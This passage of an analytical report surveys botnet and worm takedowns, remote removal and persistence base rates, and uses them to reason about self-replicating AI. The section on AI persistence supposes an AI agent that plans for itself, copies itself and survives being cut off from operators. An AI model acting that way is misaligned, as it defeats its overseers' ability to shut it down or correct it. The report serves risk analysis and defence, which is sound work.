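The researchers first had to find the infected machines. A crawler gets one machine's list of other infected machines, contacts those for their lists, and so on. But it can't contact machines behind a home router or firewall that refuses incoming connections, and these made up 60% to 87% of the machines it learned about. The researchers therefore also planted sensors, which posed as infected machines and waited for others to contact them. In the larger Sality network, the crawler found 22,351 addresses in a day and the sensor found 912,090, about 40 times as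 many.

To sinkhole such a botnet, defenders have to get the sinkhole onto the machines' lists, remove the other entries, and block any backup channel. Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of this attack and tried them on the live networks, with these results:

| Family | Addresses seen in a day | What helped or hindered the attack | Resistance to sinkholing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | At least 15,000 (crawler only) | One message could replace a machine's whole list | Low |
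| ZeroAccess | About 1.4 million | Machines readily accepted new entries, and there was no backup channel | Low |
| Sality | About 1 million | Machines kept neighbours that had answered correctly in the past | Very high |
| Zeus | About 193,000, from roughly 140,000 machines | Machines blocked addresses that made too many requests, and had a backup channel | Very high |

If a machine infected with Zeus received no update for seven days, it fell back on some fixed addresses and then on a list of 1,000 generated domain names that changed every week. Sinkholing the machine-to-machine links alone would therefore have cut the operators off for only about a week.

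An old botnet may have survived because nobody with enough resources had tried to stop it, so its age is poor evidence that defenders couldn't. ZeroAccess had been running since 2009, longer than most of the others, although it was one of the easiest to sinkhole. Researchers sinkholed two versions of Kelihos, in September 2011 and March 2012, but by November 2012 a third version with nearly the same design was active.

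Like Conficker, all four families accepted only signed commands, so defenders could not order the infected machines to delete the malware. Rossow and colleagues suggested that police could get around this by seizing the equipment the operators used to issue commands. Police later did something similar against Emotet.

### GameOver Zeus: the operators lose the machines

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011 and stole banking passwords. Researchers estimated that it had infected 500,000 to 1 million computers, and the FBI estimated losses of more than $100 million, according to the US Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014).

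Rossow and colleagues had concluded that sinkholing it would take an attack on the machine-to-machine links together with the cooperation of several domain registries. The authorities did both. Caldwell (2014), in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*, describes the operation:

1. On 7 May, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk.
2. On 28 May, American prosecutors obtained court orders that let them redirect infected computers to a substitute server.
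3. From 30 May, police in several countries seized more servers while technical teams redirected the infected computers. The operators tried countermeasures throughout the weekend.
4. By 2 June, the teams had freed more than 300,000 computers from the operators' control.

The teams also had to deal with the generated domains. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014), a non-profit that helped run the sinkholes, lists six endings for these domains, including Russia's .ru, and describes police seizing names under the other five.

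Six weeks later, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were contacting only the substitute server, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The number of infected computers had also fallen by 31%. CRN's *DOJ* puts it at 200,407 on 6 June and 137,863 on 7 July, a decline of about 8% a week, around nine times as fast as Conficker's decline in the median country. GameOver Zeus could not infect new machines by itself, the case had been in the news, and internet providers were contacting customers.

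The clean-up then slowed. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) reports that sinkholes still logged an average of about 95,000 addresses a day between October 2014 and November 2015. In one of its datasets, Japan's daily average fell from 3,981 addresses in the last weeks of 2014 to 1,780 in 2015, and Italy's from 3,347 to 1,465. Both declines are roughly 3% a week, close to the rate for Conficker's variant C, another program with no known way to infect new machines. At 3% a week, removing 99% of the copies would take about three years, compared with one year at the first month's rate.

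On 10 July 2014, the day before the government filed its progress report, a new version of GameOver Zeus began arriving in spam. It shared about 90% of its code with the original, according to journalist Brian Krebs's site KrebsOnSecurity (2014). Dell SecureWorks (2014), a security company, found that it had no machine-to-machine links and relied on 1,000 generated domains a day. Those links had made the original so hard to disrupt, and the operators perhaps dropped them because defenders had learned how to defeat them.

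The new botnet was small. Dell SecureWorks registered one of its domains and saw 177 infected machines in 12 hours. Later counts by the security company Arbor Networks, reported in SC Magazine, rose from 429 victims to 8,494 after a large spam campaign, then fell to 6,173 as people cleaned their computers. The peak was about 4% of the number still infected with the original in early June. The defenders kept control of the old network, so the operators had to rebuild from almost nothing. Evgeniy Bogachev, the man charged with running the original botnet, was still free, and Arbor's researchers expected the new version to keep growing until somebody prosecuted the people behind it.

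### Emotet: removed in April, back in November

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. Police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* put the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million, but investigators based that figure on addresses collected over nine and a half months, so the number infected on any one day was probably much lower.

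Infected computers regularly downloaded updates from Emotet's servers. Police replaced the malware on those servers with a file of their own, and the computers installed it as an update. The file cut the computers off from the operators and contained a timer. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* says the timer was set to remove Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's clock. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers at roughly a million.

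This is the closest any large botnet has come to a recall, although the police carried it out, not the authors. The police needed three months, mostly spent waiting for the timer, while owners of machines infected with Conficker would have needed about ten years to remove 99% of the copies. There seems to be no published count of the computers that missed the update.

Emotet was back by 15 November, less than seven months after the removal. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), the people behind TrickBot, another botnet, helped Emotet's operators by installing the new Emotet on computers they already controlled. Emotet had previously spread TrickBot, and the police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, so some of these computers may have been ones that police had cleaned of Emotet in April.

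The rebuilt Emotet botnet grew slowly at first. Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 infected machines between November 2021 and early March 2022, most of which joined after mid-January. The operators had changed the encryption and, at least temporarily, stopped using victims' computers as relays. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* reports that Emotet went quiet in July 2022 and became active again in November.

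Emotet is hard to score because it returned. The removal of its copies was one of the fastest clean-ups on record, but police stopped its operators for only ten months. The rebuilt botnet should probably get its own recording sheet, with a note of which botnet it replaced. Otherwise, one person could count the same case as a success and another as a failure.

### Mirai: the code outlives its authors

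Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It tried a short list of factory-set passwords on cameras, routers and other household devices, and its operators used the infected devices to overload websites with traffic. On 30 September, one of its authors published the source code.

By then Mirai had infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The total reached 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The later figures include botnets that other people built from the published code. Dozens of variants appeared, and their operators competed for the same devices.

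The number of devices infected with Mirai fell by about 13% a week from the peak, faster than GameOver Zeus in its first month, though no police operation had taken down the whole Mirai family. Like the Morris worm, Mirai stayed in memory, so a restart removed it. But a restarted device that kept its factory password could soon be infected again, so the decline must also have had other causes, such as owners or internet providers closing off the devices.

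Mirai's three authors pleaded guilty in an American court in December 2017. The pleas could stop them from rebuilding their botnet, but did not stop anyone else who had the code from using it. Aisuru, which researchers class as a descendant of Mirai, emerged in late 2024. By mid-2025 its operators were launching attacks of record size, and in October they used it to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) recounts.

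A home router normally blocks outside connections to the devices behind it, which had limited Mirai's reach. Kimwolf got around this by abusing residential proxy networks, services that route their customers' traffic through other people's home devices. Once inside a home network, it could infect other devices there. The security company Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, but this slowed Kimwolf's spread only somewhat. By late January, it had infected more than 2 million devices.

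On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities announced they had disrupted the command servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The Justice Department (2026) put the total at more than 3 million infected devices, five times Mirai's peak almost ten years earlier. In May, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police had arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. There appears to be no public count of the devices that stayed infected after the servers went down, so it is too early to say whether this disruption lasted longer than earlier ones.

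### BADBOX 2.0: infected before it is sold

BADBOX, first detected in late 2022, infects television boxes, tablets and projectors that run a free version of Android without Google's security protections. Many of these devices come with the malware already installed. Cleaning one device does not stop sellers from selling more infected ones, and an owner may have no practical way to get rid of preinstalled malware except to throw the device away.

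In March 2025, defenders took over several domains used by BADBOX 2.0, the successor to BADBOX, and cut off about 500,000 devices, according to Red Hot Cyber. The FBI later said the botnet was growing again as people bought more of the devices. In July, Google sued the unidentified operators and put the number of infected devices at over 10 million. If both figures are right, the March operation reached about a twentieth of the botnet.

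The people running Kimwolf may have broken into the control panel of another botnet, BADBOX 2.0. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) describes a screenshot they shared that indicated this. The screenshot is weak evidence because it came from criminals who liked to brag. But surviving copies of malware don't necessarily stay under the control of the operator who installed them, and whoever captures the command channel can take over millions of devices without infecting any themselves.

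The recording sheets for the four main cases are:

| Entry | GameOver Zeus (2011) | Emotet (2014) | Mirai (2016) | BADBOX 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended spread | Wide; no number | Wide; no number | Wide; no number | Wide; no number |
| Authors' means of recall | Signed updates; no known use for removal | Updates, which police used to remove it | None for other people's versions | Command servers; no known use for removal |
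| Peak size | Estimated at 500,000 to 1 million | Unknown; 1.6 million addresses in under ten months | About 600,000, with variants | Over 10 million reported in 2025 |
| Time to neutralisation | Under three years from first appearance; days once the redirection began | Almost seven years from first appearance | Never, for the family as a whole | Not achieved by January 2026 |
| Time to 90% and 99% removal | Not observed; about 1.5 and 3 years at the 2015 rate | No count; most copies apparently removed three months after the seizure | Not observed; down 83% in three months | No figure |
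| Residual population | About 95,000 addresses a day in 2014–15 | No figure | About 100,000 in February 2017 | No figure |
| Harm after neutralisation | New version within six weeks | New version within ten months | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Quality of the count | Good after the takeover | Fair; cumulative addresses | Good | Fair; a company's figure |
| Kind of persistence | Survival without orders; rebuilding | Rebuilding | Reuse | Survival, with new devices added |

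### Which kind of persistence matters for AI

The surviving copies of GameOver Zeus did little harm after June 2014 because they kept contacting a court-approved server for commands. An AI agent that could plan for itself would not need commands, so cutting it off from an operator might not stop it, and its survival would be more serious than that of any of these botnets.

The people behind GameOver Zeus and Emotet could start again because they still had their code, their criminal contacts and their freedom. An arrest can take away their freedom, which is why Arbor's researchers emphasized prosecution so strongly. If an AI system could obtain computing power and copy itself without human help, rebuilding would also be easier, because any surviving copy could do the operator's job. Removing 99% of the copies would then be like seizing 99% of a botnet's machines while its operator remained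 free. No botnet has worked this way, so these cases can show how quickly a determined human rebuilds, but not whether an AI system could.

Reuse requires no such assumption about what AI systems can do. Once developers publish a model's weights, prosecuting the first person to misuse them does not remove the other copies. Mirai is the best evidence here. Two months after its source code was published, twice as many devices were infected, and its descendants were still causing damage almost ten years later.

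## Removing code from other people's machines

Most of the operations described so far cut infected computers off from the people controlling them but left the malware in place. Removing it means changing what runs on other people's computers. Police did this to Emotet in 2021 by sending a replacement file as an update. In other cases, people have triggered kill switches, ordered a worm to delete itself, released a second worm against the first, or withdrawn infected files from a central platform. Each method has worked at least partly, but some of the best results depended on luck.

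### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

The WannaCry worm began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on 12 May 2017, and by early afternoon it had hit hospitals across Britain. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, got a copy, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered domain name, and registered the name. This stopped WannaCry, though he did not know it at the time. As he explained the next day in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), registering such names was routine for him. He had registered several thousand in the past year to count infected machines and look for ways to disable the malware.

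Each new copy of the worm tried to connect to that domain before it did any damage. It exited if the connection succeeded; otherwise, it encrypted the computer's files and looked for other computers to infect. Hutchins learned this only in the evening, after an employee had wrongly told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. He ran the worm on a test machine and nothing happened. He then blocked the domain and ran it again, and it encrypted the machine.

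Hutchins thinks WannaCry's authors meant its domain check to detect analysis, not to serve as a kill switch. Researchers often study malware in a sandbox that answers every request, including requests for domains that don't exist. If malware gets an answer from an unregistered domain, it is probably in a sandbox and can exit to avoid being studied. Necurs, another malware program, checks more carefully by trying five random names and exiting only if all five lead to the same address. WannaCry relied on a single fixed name, so anyone could stop new infections worldwide by registering it.

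The switch did not help machines that couldn't reach the domain, so copies still encrypted files on networks without a direct internet connection or behind firewalls that blocked the name. Defenders normally block domains that malware contacts, but blocking this one would have restarted the worm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to ensure that nobody mistook Hutchins's server for a criminal one. The server was close to its maximum load that afternoon, and if it had failed, new copies would have started encrypting files again. Somebody has to keep the domain online for as long as copies remain, so this too is only control in Dowdle's sense.

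The fix was also easy to undo. Hutchins warned that attackers could delete the domain check and release the worm again. Variants appeared within days, but at least some of them kept the check and only changed the domain name. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes a variant whose domain the company registered on 15 May, when copies were contacting it about once a second.

### Mozi: an update from someone with the key

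Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices. The Record reports that it had infected more than 1.5 million devices since its discovery in 2019, and that China arrested its creators in 2021. The botnet kept running after the arrests and still had over 200,000 infected devices in 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*, though the full number may be higher.

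Mozi's activity then collapsed, in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. On 27 September, the security company ESET found the probable cause. Somebody had sent a message eight times through Mozi's own network, telling devices to download an update. The update stopped and replaced the original program and closed off several of the device's ports. It started up with the device in the same way as Mozi but had none of Mozi's networking functions, so it could not spread or receive commands.

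The message carried a valid signature made with the botnet's own private key, so ESET suspects that it came from either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. Nobody has admitted sending it. ESET found the update seven weeks after the first drop in activity, so its role in the August collapse is inferred, but the inference is strong because the botnet failed one country at a time.

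Signed commands had prevented defenders from ordering a clean-up of Conficker and the peer-to-peer botnets. In Mozi, they allowed one person with the key to disable nearly the whole network. If the creators acted freely, they recalled their own botnet. If the police forced them to do it, the case shows why investigators should look for keys when they arrest someone. In both cases, a program that the owners never installed remains on their devices.

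### The PlugX worm and its delete command

PlugX is a remote-control program that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used since at least 2008. One version, compiled in July 2020, also spreads on USB drives. It hides the user's files in a folder and leaves a shortcut in their place. Opening the shortcut shows the files as usual but also installs the worm, which then infects other drives plugged into that computer. This version spreads only partly on its own, because somebody has to open the shortcut on each new computer.

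All of its copies contacted a server at one fixed internet address. By September 2023 the operators had given up the address, and the French security company Sekoia acquired it for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses then contacted the server each day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months, from over 170 countries. As with Conficker, the daily figure is the better guide to the number of infected machines.

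Unlike Conficker, this worm did not check signatures. Its messages were encrypted, but half of the key was in the program and the server supplied the other half. Whoever held the server's address could therefore send commands to every copy, and anyone else could have taken over the botnet by buying that address for $7.

Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to remove the worm:

- The worm had a built-in delete command. A single reply from the server could trigger it, and the same reply worked on every computer, but it left any USB drive infected.
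- Six replies could install and run a small program that cleaned both the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time. This was more intrusive because it rearranged the folders on the owner's drive and deleted files that the worm had collected.

The campaign mainly used the delete command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Neither method could reach computers on networks without an internet connection, the kind the USB function was designed to enter. Nor could either method reach an infected drive that was not plugged in, which could still infect a computer years later. Paganini (2024), in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*, quotes Sekoia's conclusion that complete removal is impossible.

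Sekoia could have sent the delete command to every computer that contacted it. But it had no legal right to change other people's computers, even to clean them, so it left the decision to each country's authorities. France began its operation on 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia took over the address. Thirty-four countries asked for the logs of infected addresses, 22 showed interest in removing the worm, and ten removed it.

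The Hacker News (2024) reports that Sekoia's system sent 59,475 removal orders to 5,539 addresses. That is about 6% of the number of addresses that contacted the server on a typical day. Sekoia explained that the most heavily infected countries had not asked for removal and that some of those that did ask had limited it to certain networks. Each address received about 11 orders on average, possibly because several computers shared an address or because infected drives kept bringing the worm back.

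The American part of the operation is the best documented. An FBI agent set out the legal basis in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one magistrate judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI did not need a warrant in each district. The FBI had invoked the same rule in an earlier affidavit to remove back doors from Microsoft Exchange mail servers (Justice Department, 2021).

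The French-controlled server obtained each infected computer's address and sent the delete command only to those in the United States. The FBI had tested the command to make sure it did not affect other files. The FBI also asked the court to keep the operation secret until January 2025, because publicity could have given the hackers time to change the malware.

The FBI needed nine 14-day warrants between late August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The Justice Department says the operation cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, or some 33 a day. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but nobody knows how many computers they represent, so the share cleaned can't be calculated.

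The affidavit describes a "consistent rate of disinfection" up to mid-December, with numerous computers still infected. If the FBI had been working through a fixed set of computers, the number disinfected each day should have fallen as fewer remained. The steady rate suggests that infected computers kept appearing, perhaps because of the USB drives.

### Welchia, the worm that removed a worm

Blaster, a Windows worm, appeared on 11 August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. It infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week. On 18 August somebody released Welchia, also called Nachi, which infected computers through the same flaw or through one in Microsoft's web server software. Welchia deleted any copy of Blaster it found, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer, and then searched for more computers to infect.

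Welchia's searching did the most damage. It sent so many test messages that it overloaded networks, including some Blaster had never reached. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm slowed web services on 50,000 US Navy computers almost to a standstill. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, and administrators were about to install the patch, which they had been testing because earlier patches had caused problems.

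CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Welchia forced Air Canada passengers to check in by hand and disrupted Kentucky's computers for food stamps and child support. More than a month after the worm's release, the US State Department's visa-screening system went down for nine hours, and no American embassy could issue a visa, according to ESJ (2003). The department had found Welchia at one of its facilities.

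Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia installed the patch improperly, which could leave a computer vulnerable and interfere with a later attempt to install the patch correctly. An administrator who found the patch on a computer therefore could not assume that it worked.

Welchia may also have done little to stop Blaster. The number of computers visibly spreading Blaster fell steeply before Welchia appeared, at first halving about every 12 hours. It then levelled off, and Blaster was still infecting new computers more than a year later. Nobody seems to have measured how many copies Welchia removed. In *Re*, the security researcher Weaver (2003) called the Navy outage the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The same objection would apply to defensive AI agents that enter computers without the owners' permission.

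Welchia's stop date worked much better than its repairs. Copies that started on or after 1 January 2004 deleted themselves. Stuxnet's stop date left the worm's files on the disk, so Welchia is the more complete example of a recall that an author built in before release.

Lewinski (2004), a network operator, reported in *Nachi (was Re* that Welchia had made up about half of all incoming connections on his network and that its traffic had vanished by mid-January. Van Dussen (2004), another operator, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of infected computers before the stop date removed the worm from the rest.

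Van Dussen's rough estimate that 20% to 30% of the computers were cleaned in the 19 weeks from 18 August to 1 January implies a removal rate of 1.2% to 1.8% a week. At that rate, 99% removal would have taken about five to eight years. That is close to the range for Conficker in the countries that removed it faster, even though Welchia was causing obvious trouble and Conficker was not. By comparison, the stop date apparently removed Welchia from most of the infected computers in under three weeks, since people only had to restart them.

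### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

A platform that distributes software can delete infected files without touching anyone's computer. The npm registry, which GitHub runs, is the main public store of JavaScript packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through it:

1. A programmer installs an infected package, and the worm runs during the installation.
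2. It searches the computer for passwords and for tokens, the digital keys that let a programmer publish packages.
3. It finds other packages that the programmer maintains, adds itself to them and publishes new versions.
4. Other programmers install those versions.

The first infected package appeared on 14 September 2025. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that "once the first person got compromised, there was no stopping it". But the registry removed individual packages quickly, including at least 25 belonging to the security company CrowdStrike. In November a new version of the worm reached almost 500 packages over three days and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories, according to CyberScoop.

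The most exact timings are for a wave on 11 May 2026 that hit TanStack, a popular set of web-development packages. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that an attacker published 84 infected versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, and that an outside researcher noticed within 20 minutes. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* adds that TanStack's maintainers flagged the versions within the hour, although it may have taken them nearer two, and that the registry deleted the files later that evening. This was the fastest removal in these cases, but the worm still reached roughly 170 packages, some of them in the separate Python registry, according to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026).

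Shai-Hulud has kept coming back. Later in May, attackers used one hijacked account to publish 639 infected versions in an hour. Four more infected packages appeared 111 days later. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* explains that npm had by then begun to hold each new package for five to 15 minutes while an automated system scanned it. The four packages got through, although they contained the same malware as in May. Another 2026 worm, ChainDrop, used Shai-Hulud's name and reached over 1,300 packages.

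The attacks have come in repeated waves partly because the worm's source code is public. Akamai found it on GitHub the day after the TanStack attack, and Unit 42, a security research group, warned that any competent attacker could now repeat the method. Mirai's source code also became public. Deleting packages does not stop attackers from using code that has already been published.

The npm registry controls only the packages, so it can't remove the worm from a programmer's computer or take back passwords that the worm has already sent to the attackers. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports researchers' advice to treat a computer as compromised even after removing the infected package. Microsoft found that ChainDrop could also add itself to programming tools' settings files in shared code, so it could spread between programmers without going through npm.

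Cancelling stolen tokens would not have prevented the TanStack attack either. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attackers stole no npm tokens and instead abused the permissions of the project's automated release system. A delay before publication could help more. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced a review period in which a package's owners must approve each new version, so that a worm could not publish hundreds of versions while the owners were asleep. That would reduce *b*, the rate of new infections, whereas deleting packages afterwards only raises *r*.

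### Scoring the six programs

| Entry | WannaCry (2017) | Mozi (2019) | PlugX worm (2020) | Blaster (2003) | Welchia (2003) | Shai-Hulud (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended spread | Unknown | Wide; no number | Unknown | Unknown | Computers open to Blaster; no number | Unknown |
| Authors' means of recall | None intended | Signed updates; somebody used them | Delete command; authors not known to have used it | None known | Stop date, which worked | None known |
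| Peak size | Unknown; hundreds of thousands in total | Unknown; over 1.5 million in total | Unknown; up to 100,000 addresses a day in 2023–24 | At least 100,000 | Unknown | Unknown; counts are of packages |
| Time to neutralisation | Hours, for the first version | About four years from discovery | About three years from compilation | No figure | About four and a half months | Hours per wave; not achieved overall |
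| Time to 90% and 99% removal | No figure | No figure; activity collapsed in about a week | Not observed | Not observed | No figure; most copies apparently gone three weeks after the stop date | Packages within hours; computers unknown |
| Residual population | No figure | Disabled copies, a few working ones | No figure; includes USB drives | Still spreading a year later | Probably very small | No figure |
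| Harm after neutralisation | New variants; encrypted files | None known | None known | Not applicable | Faulty patches | New waves; stolen passwords |
| Quality of the count | Fair | Fair | Good for addresses, poor for computers | Fair | Poor; operators' estimates | Good for packages only |

The share of successes in this table probably overstates how often remote removal works, because successful attempts make the news. When a researcher studies a botnet's commands for a month and finds no weakness, the failure usually goes unreported.

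### What remote removal depends on

Defenders need some way to control the copies. WannaCry's copies checked a domain, PlugX's contacted a fixed address, and Mozi's passed updates to each other. Blaster had no known command channel, so Welchia had to break into each computer separately, and its search for those computers clogged networks. Defenders therefore have a reason to take over a command channel instead of shutting it down. If a hosting company had blocked the PlugX address, the copies could not have received the delete command.

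The copies also have to accept the instructions sent to them, and Conficker's accepted only those signed by its authors. Defenders could stop WannaCry and PlugX because, by luck, both lacked protections that other criminals were already using. Getting hold of Mozi's key may have been ordinary police work.

Legal authority depends largely on preparation. Hutchins needed nobody's permission because he bought an unclaimed domain and sent no commands, and a registry can delete packages under its own rules. But France took ten months to begin changing the contents of other people's computers, and 24 of the 34 countries that asked for Sekoia's logs never did. An advance agreement could shorten the delay, although machines in countries that do not take part will stay infected.

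Some machines will be unreachable whatever the law allows. For PlugX these were mostly unplugged drives and isolated networks, and for Shai-Hulud they were programmers' own computers. A stop date written into the code would still work there because it needs no connection.

The remaining condition is that the operators don't resist. Luckily, PlugX's operators had abandoned their server, though the FBI still worked in secret in case they noticed. Shai-Hulud's operators were active. TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* describes a dead-man switch in one 2026 version that could delete a victim's files, apparently in response to being cut off. A company that finds this version must decide whether to disconnect the infected computer at once, which would stop the theft but might destroy the data.

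## Calculating base rates and eradication times

How often released software "escapes" depends heavily on what counts as escape. Among the 19 programs with a recording sheet, defenders have failed to neutralise about a fifth of those with a clear answer. Around two thirds probably still had a running copy somewhere five years after release. Both figures come from programs that people remember, and most self-copying programs were forgotten because they hardly spread.

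### The pooled table

Each column below shows one of the four events, worded so that "yes" means the program was harder to control. A question mark means the record is inconclusive. "Unfinished" marks a censored case, where observers stopped looking before five years had passed.

| Program | Spread further than intended | Authors had no means of recall | Not neutralised | A copy running after five years |
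|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox PARC worm (reported 1982) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Morris (1988) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Code Red (2001) | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| Slammer (2003) | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Blaster (2003) | ? | Yes | ? | Unfinished |
| Welchia (2003) | ? | No | No | No |
| Witty (2004) | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| fast16 (about 2005) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Conficker (2008) | ? | No | No | Yes |
| Stuxnet (2009) | Yes | No | No | No |
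| GameOver Zeus (2011) | No | No | No | Unfinished |
| Emotet (2014) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mirai (2016) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WannaCry (2017) | ? | Yes | No | ? |
| NotPetya (2017) | Yes | Yes | No | ? |
| Mozi (2019) | No | No | No | Unfinished |
| PlugX worm (2020) | ? | No | No | Unfinished |
| BADBOX 2.0 (2025) | No | No | Yes | Unfinished |
| Shai-Hulud (2025) | ? | Yes | Yes | Unfinished |

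Several of these answers are judgement calls. "No means of recall" includes programs for which nobody has found one. A stop date counts as a means of recall, although an author can't bring it forward. Without that rule, Stuxnet and Welchia would change to "yes". Emotet counts as neutralised because it passed the six-month threshold, and the rebuilt botnet would be a new case. Mirai counts as a family, including the versions other people made. Monitors saw Slammer's packets "for years", which is assumed here to mean at least five.

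Leaving out the unknown and unfinished cases gives these shares:

| Event | Yes | Known answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread further than intended | 3 | 9 | 33% | 10% to 65% |
| Authors had no means of recall | 9 | 18 | 50% | 28% to 72% |
| Not neutralised | 3 | 14 | 21% | 6% to 47% |
| A copy running after five years | 4 | 8 | 50% | 20% to 80% |

Half of the authors had some means of recall, but we know of only three programs that their own authors ended that way: the Xerox worm, Stuxnet and Welchia. Mozi may be a fourth. Most of the other authors were criminals who wanted their programs to keep running, so the recall figure is weak evidence of how often an author who wanted to recall a program would succeed.

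BADBOX 2.0 and Shai-Hulud count as not neutralised, but both are recent and defenders may still stop them. If they do, only Mirai remains, and the share not neutralised falls to 1 in 14, or 7%, with an interval of 1% to 29%.

### How the intervals work

The usual textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. For 3 cases out of 14, it runs from slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate, to 43%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that this formula is unreliable even with larger samples. When the true rate is 50%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 95% of the time with 17 cases but only 90% of the time with 18.

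For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either of two alternatives. The one used here, the Jeffreys interval, starts from a beta distribution, a curve that describes how plausible each possible rate between 0 and 1 is. Before any data, the curve is Beta(½, ½). After *x* cases out of *n*, it becomes:

Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½)

Defenders have not neutralised three of the 14 programs, so the distribution is Beta(3.5, 11.5). Its mean is 3.5 / (3.5 + 11.5), or 23%. Cutting off 2.5% of the area at each end leaves a range of 6.4% to 46.9%, which matches the limits that Brown and colleagues list for 3 out of 14.

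The same curve can predict a batch of future cases, using what statisticians call the beta-binomial distribution. The chance that defenders neutralise all of the next five programs is:

(11.5/15) × (12.5/16) × (13.5/17) × (14.5/18) × (15.5/19) = 31%

Each fraction is slightly higher than the last, because each success would be further evidence that the underlying failure rate is low.

These intervals account for chance variation in a small sample, but they assume that each case is an independent draw from the population of interest. The 19 programs aren't independent, since Welchia was a response to Blaster, and WannaCry and NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw. A bigger problem is that the 19 programs aren't a random sample.

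### Programs that never spread

People write about worms that infected many machines, so a worm that reached six computers and stopped spreading has no recording sheet and is missing from the denominator of every share above.

The best evidence on how many such programs there are comes from IBM, whose researchers recorded every virus incident on several hundred thousand PCs for six years. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that thousands of viruses existed for DOS, the operating system most PCs then used, but that fewer than 10% had ever turned up in a real incident on those machines. The rest rarely appeared outside antivirus researchers' collections. Over one year, ten viruses caused more than two thirds of incidents. About a hundred others caused the remainder, and most of those appeared only once.

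*Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993), an earlier paper by the same team, also found that many viruses fail to thrive and that even successful ones spread much more slowly than some people had claimed.

Part of the reason is the threshold described at the start, where a program dies out if *b*, the rate of new infections, is below *r*, the removal rate. But White and colleagues point out that a virus above the threshold can also die out early by chance. In the simplest model, a program that starts on one machine has an *r*/*b* chance of dying out before it gets established. The invented worm with *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1 would die out a third of the time, although each copy produces three successors on average.

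If the IBM figure also held for the programs in the pooled table, there would be nine others that failed to spread for each of the eight with a known five-year outcome. The share with a copy running after five years would then fall from 4 in 8 to 4 in 80, or 5%.

This correction is rough. DOS viruses spread mostly through shared floppy disks, which modern worms don't need. The monitored PCs belonged to large, mainly American organisations that managed incidents centrally, so the researchers may have missed viruses that circulated among home users or in other countries. Some viruses in the collections may never have been released, and those provide no evidence about what happens after release.

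Whether to make the correction depends on the question. The failures belong in an estimate of what happens when a person releases a self-copying program, but not in an estimate of what happens once a program is on 10,000 machines.

### Programs that nobody has found

Hidden programs bias the rates in the opposite direction. Fast16 apparently went about 20 years without a public analysis, and any program that is still hidden is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Such programs are likely to be long-lived, since a program can survive because nobody is looking for it.

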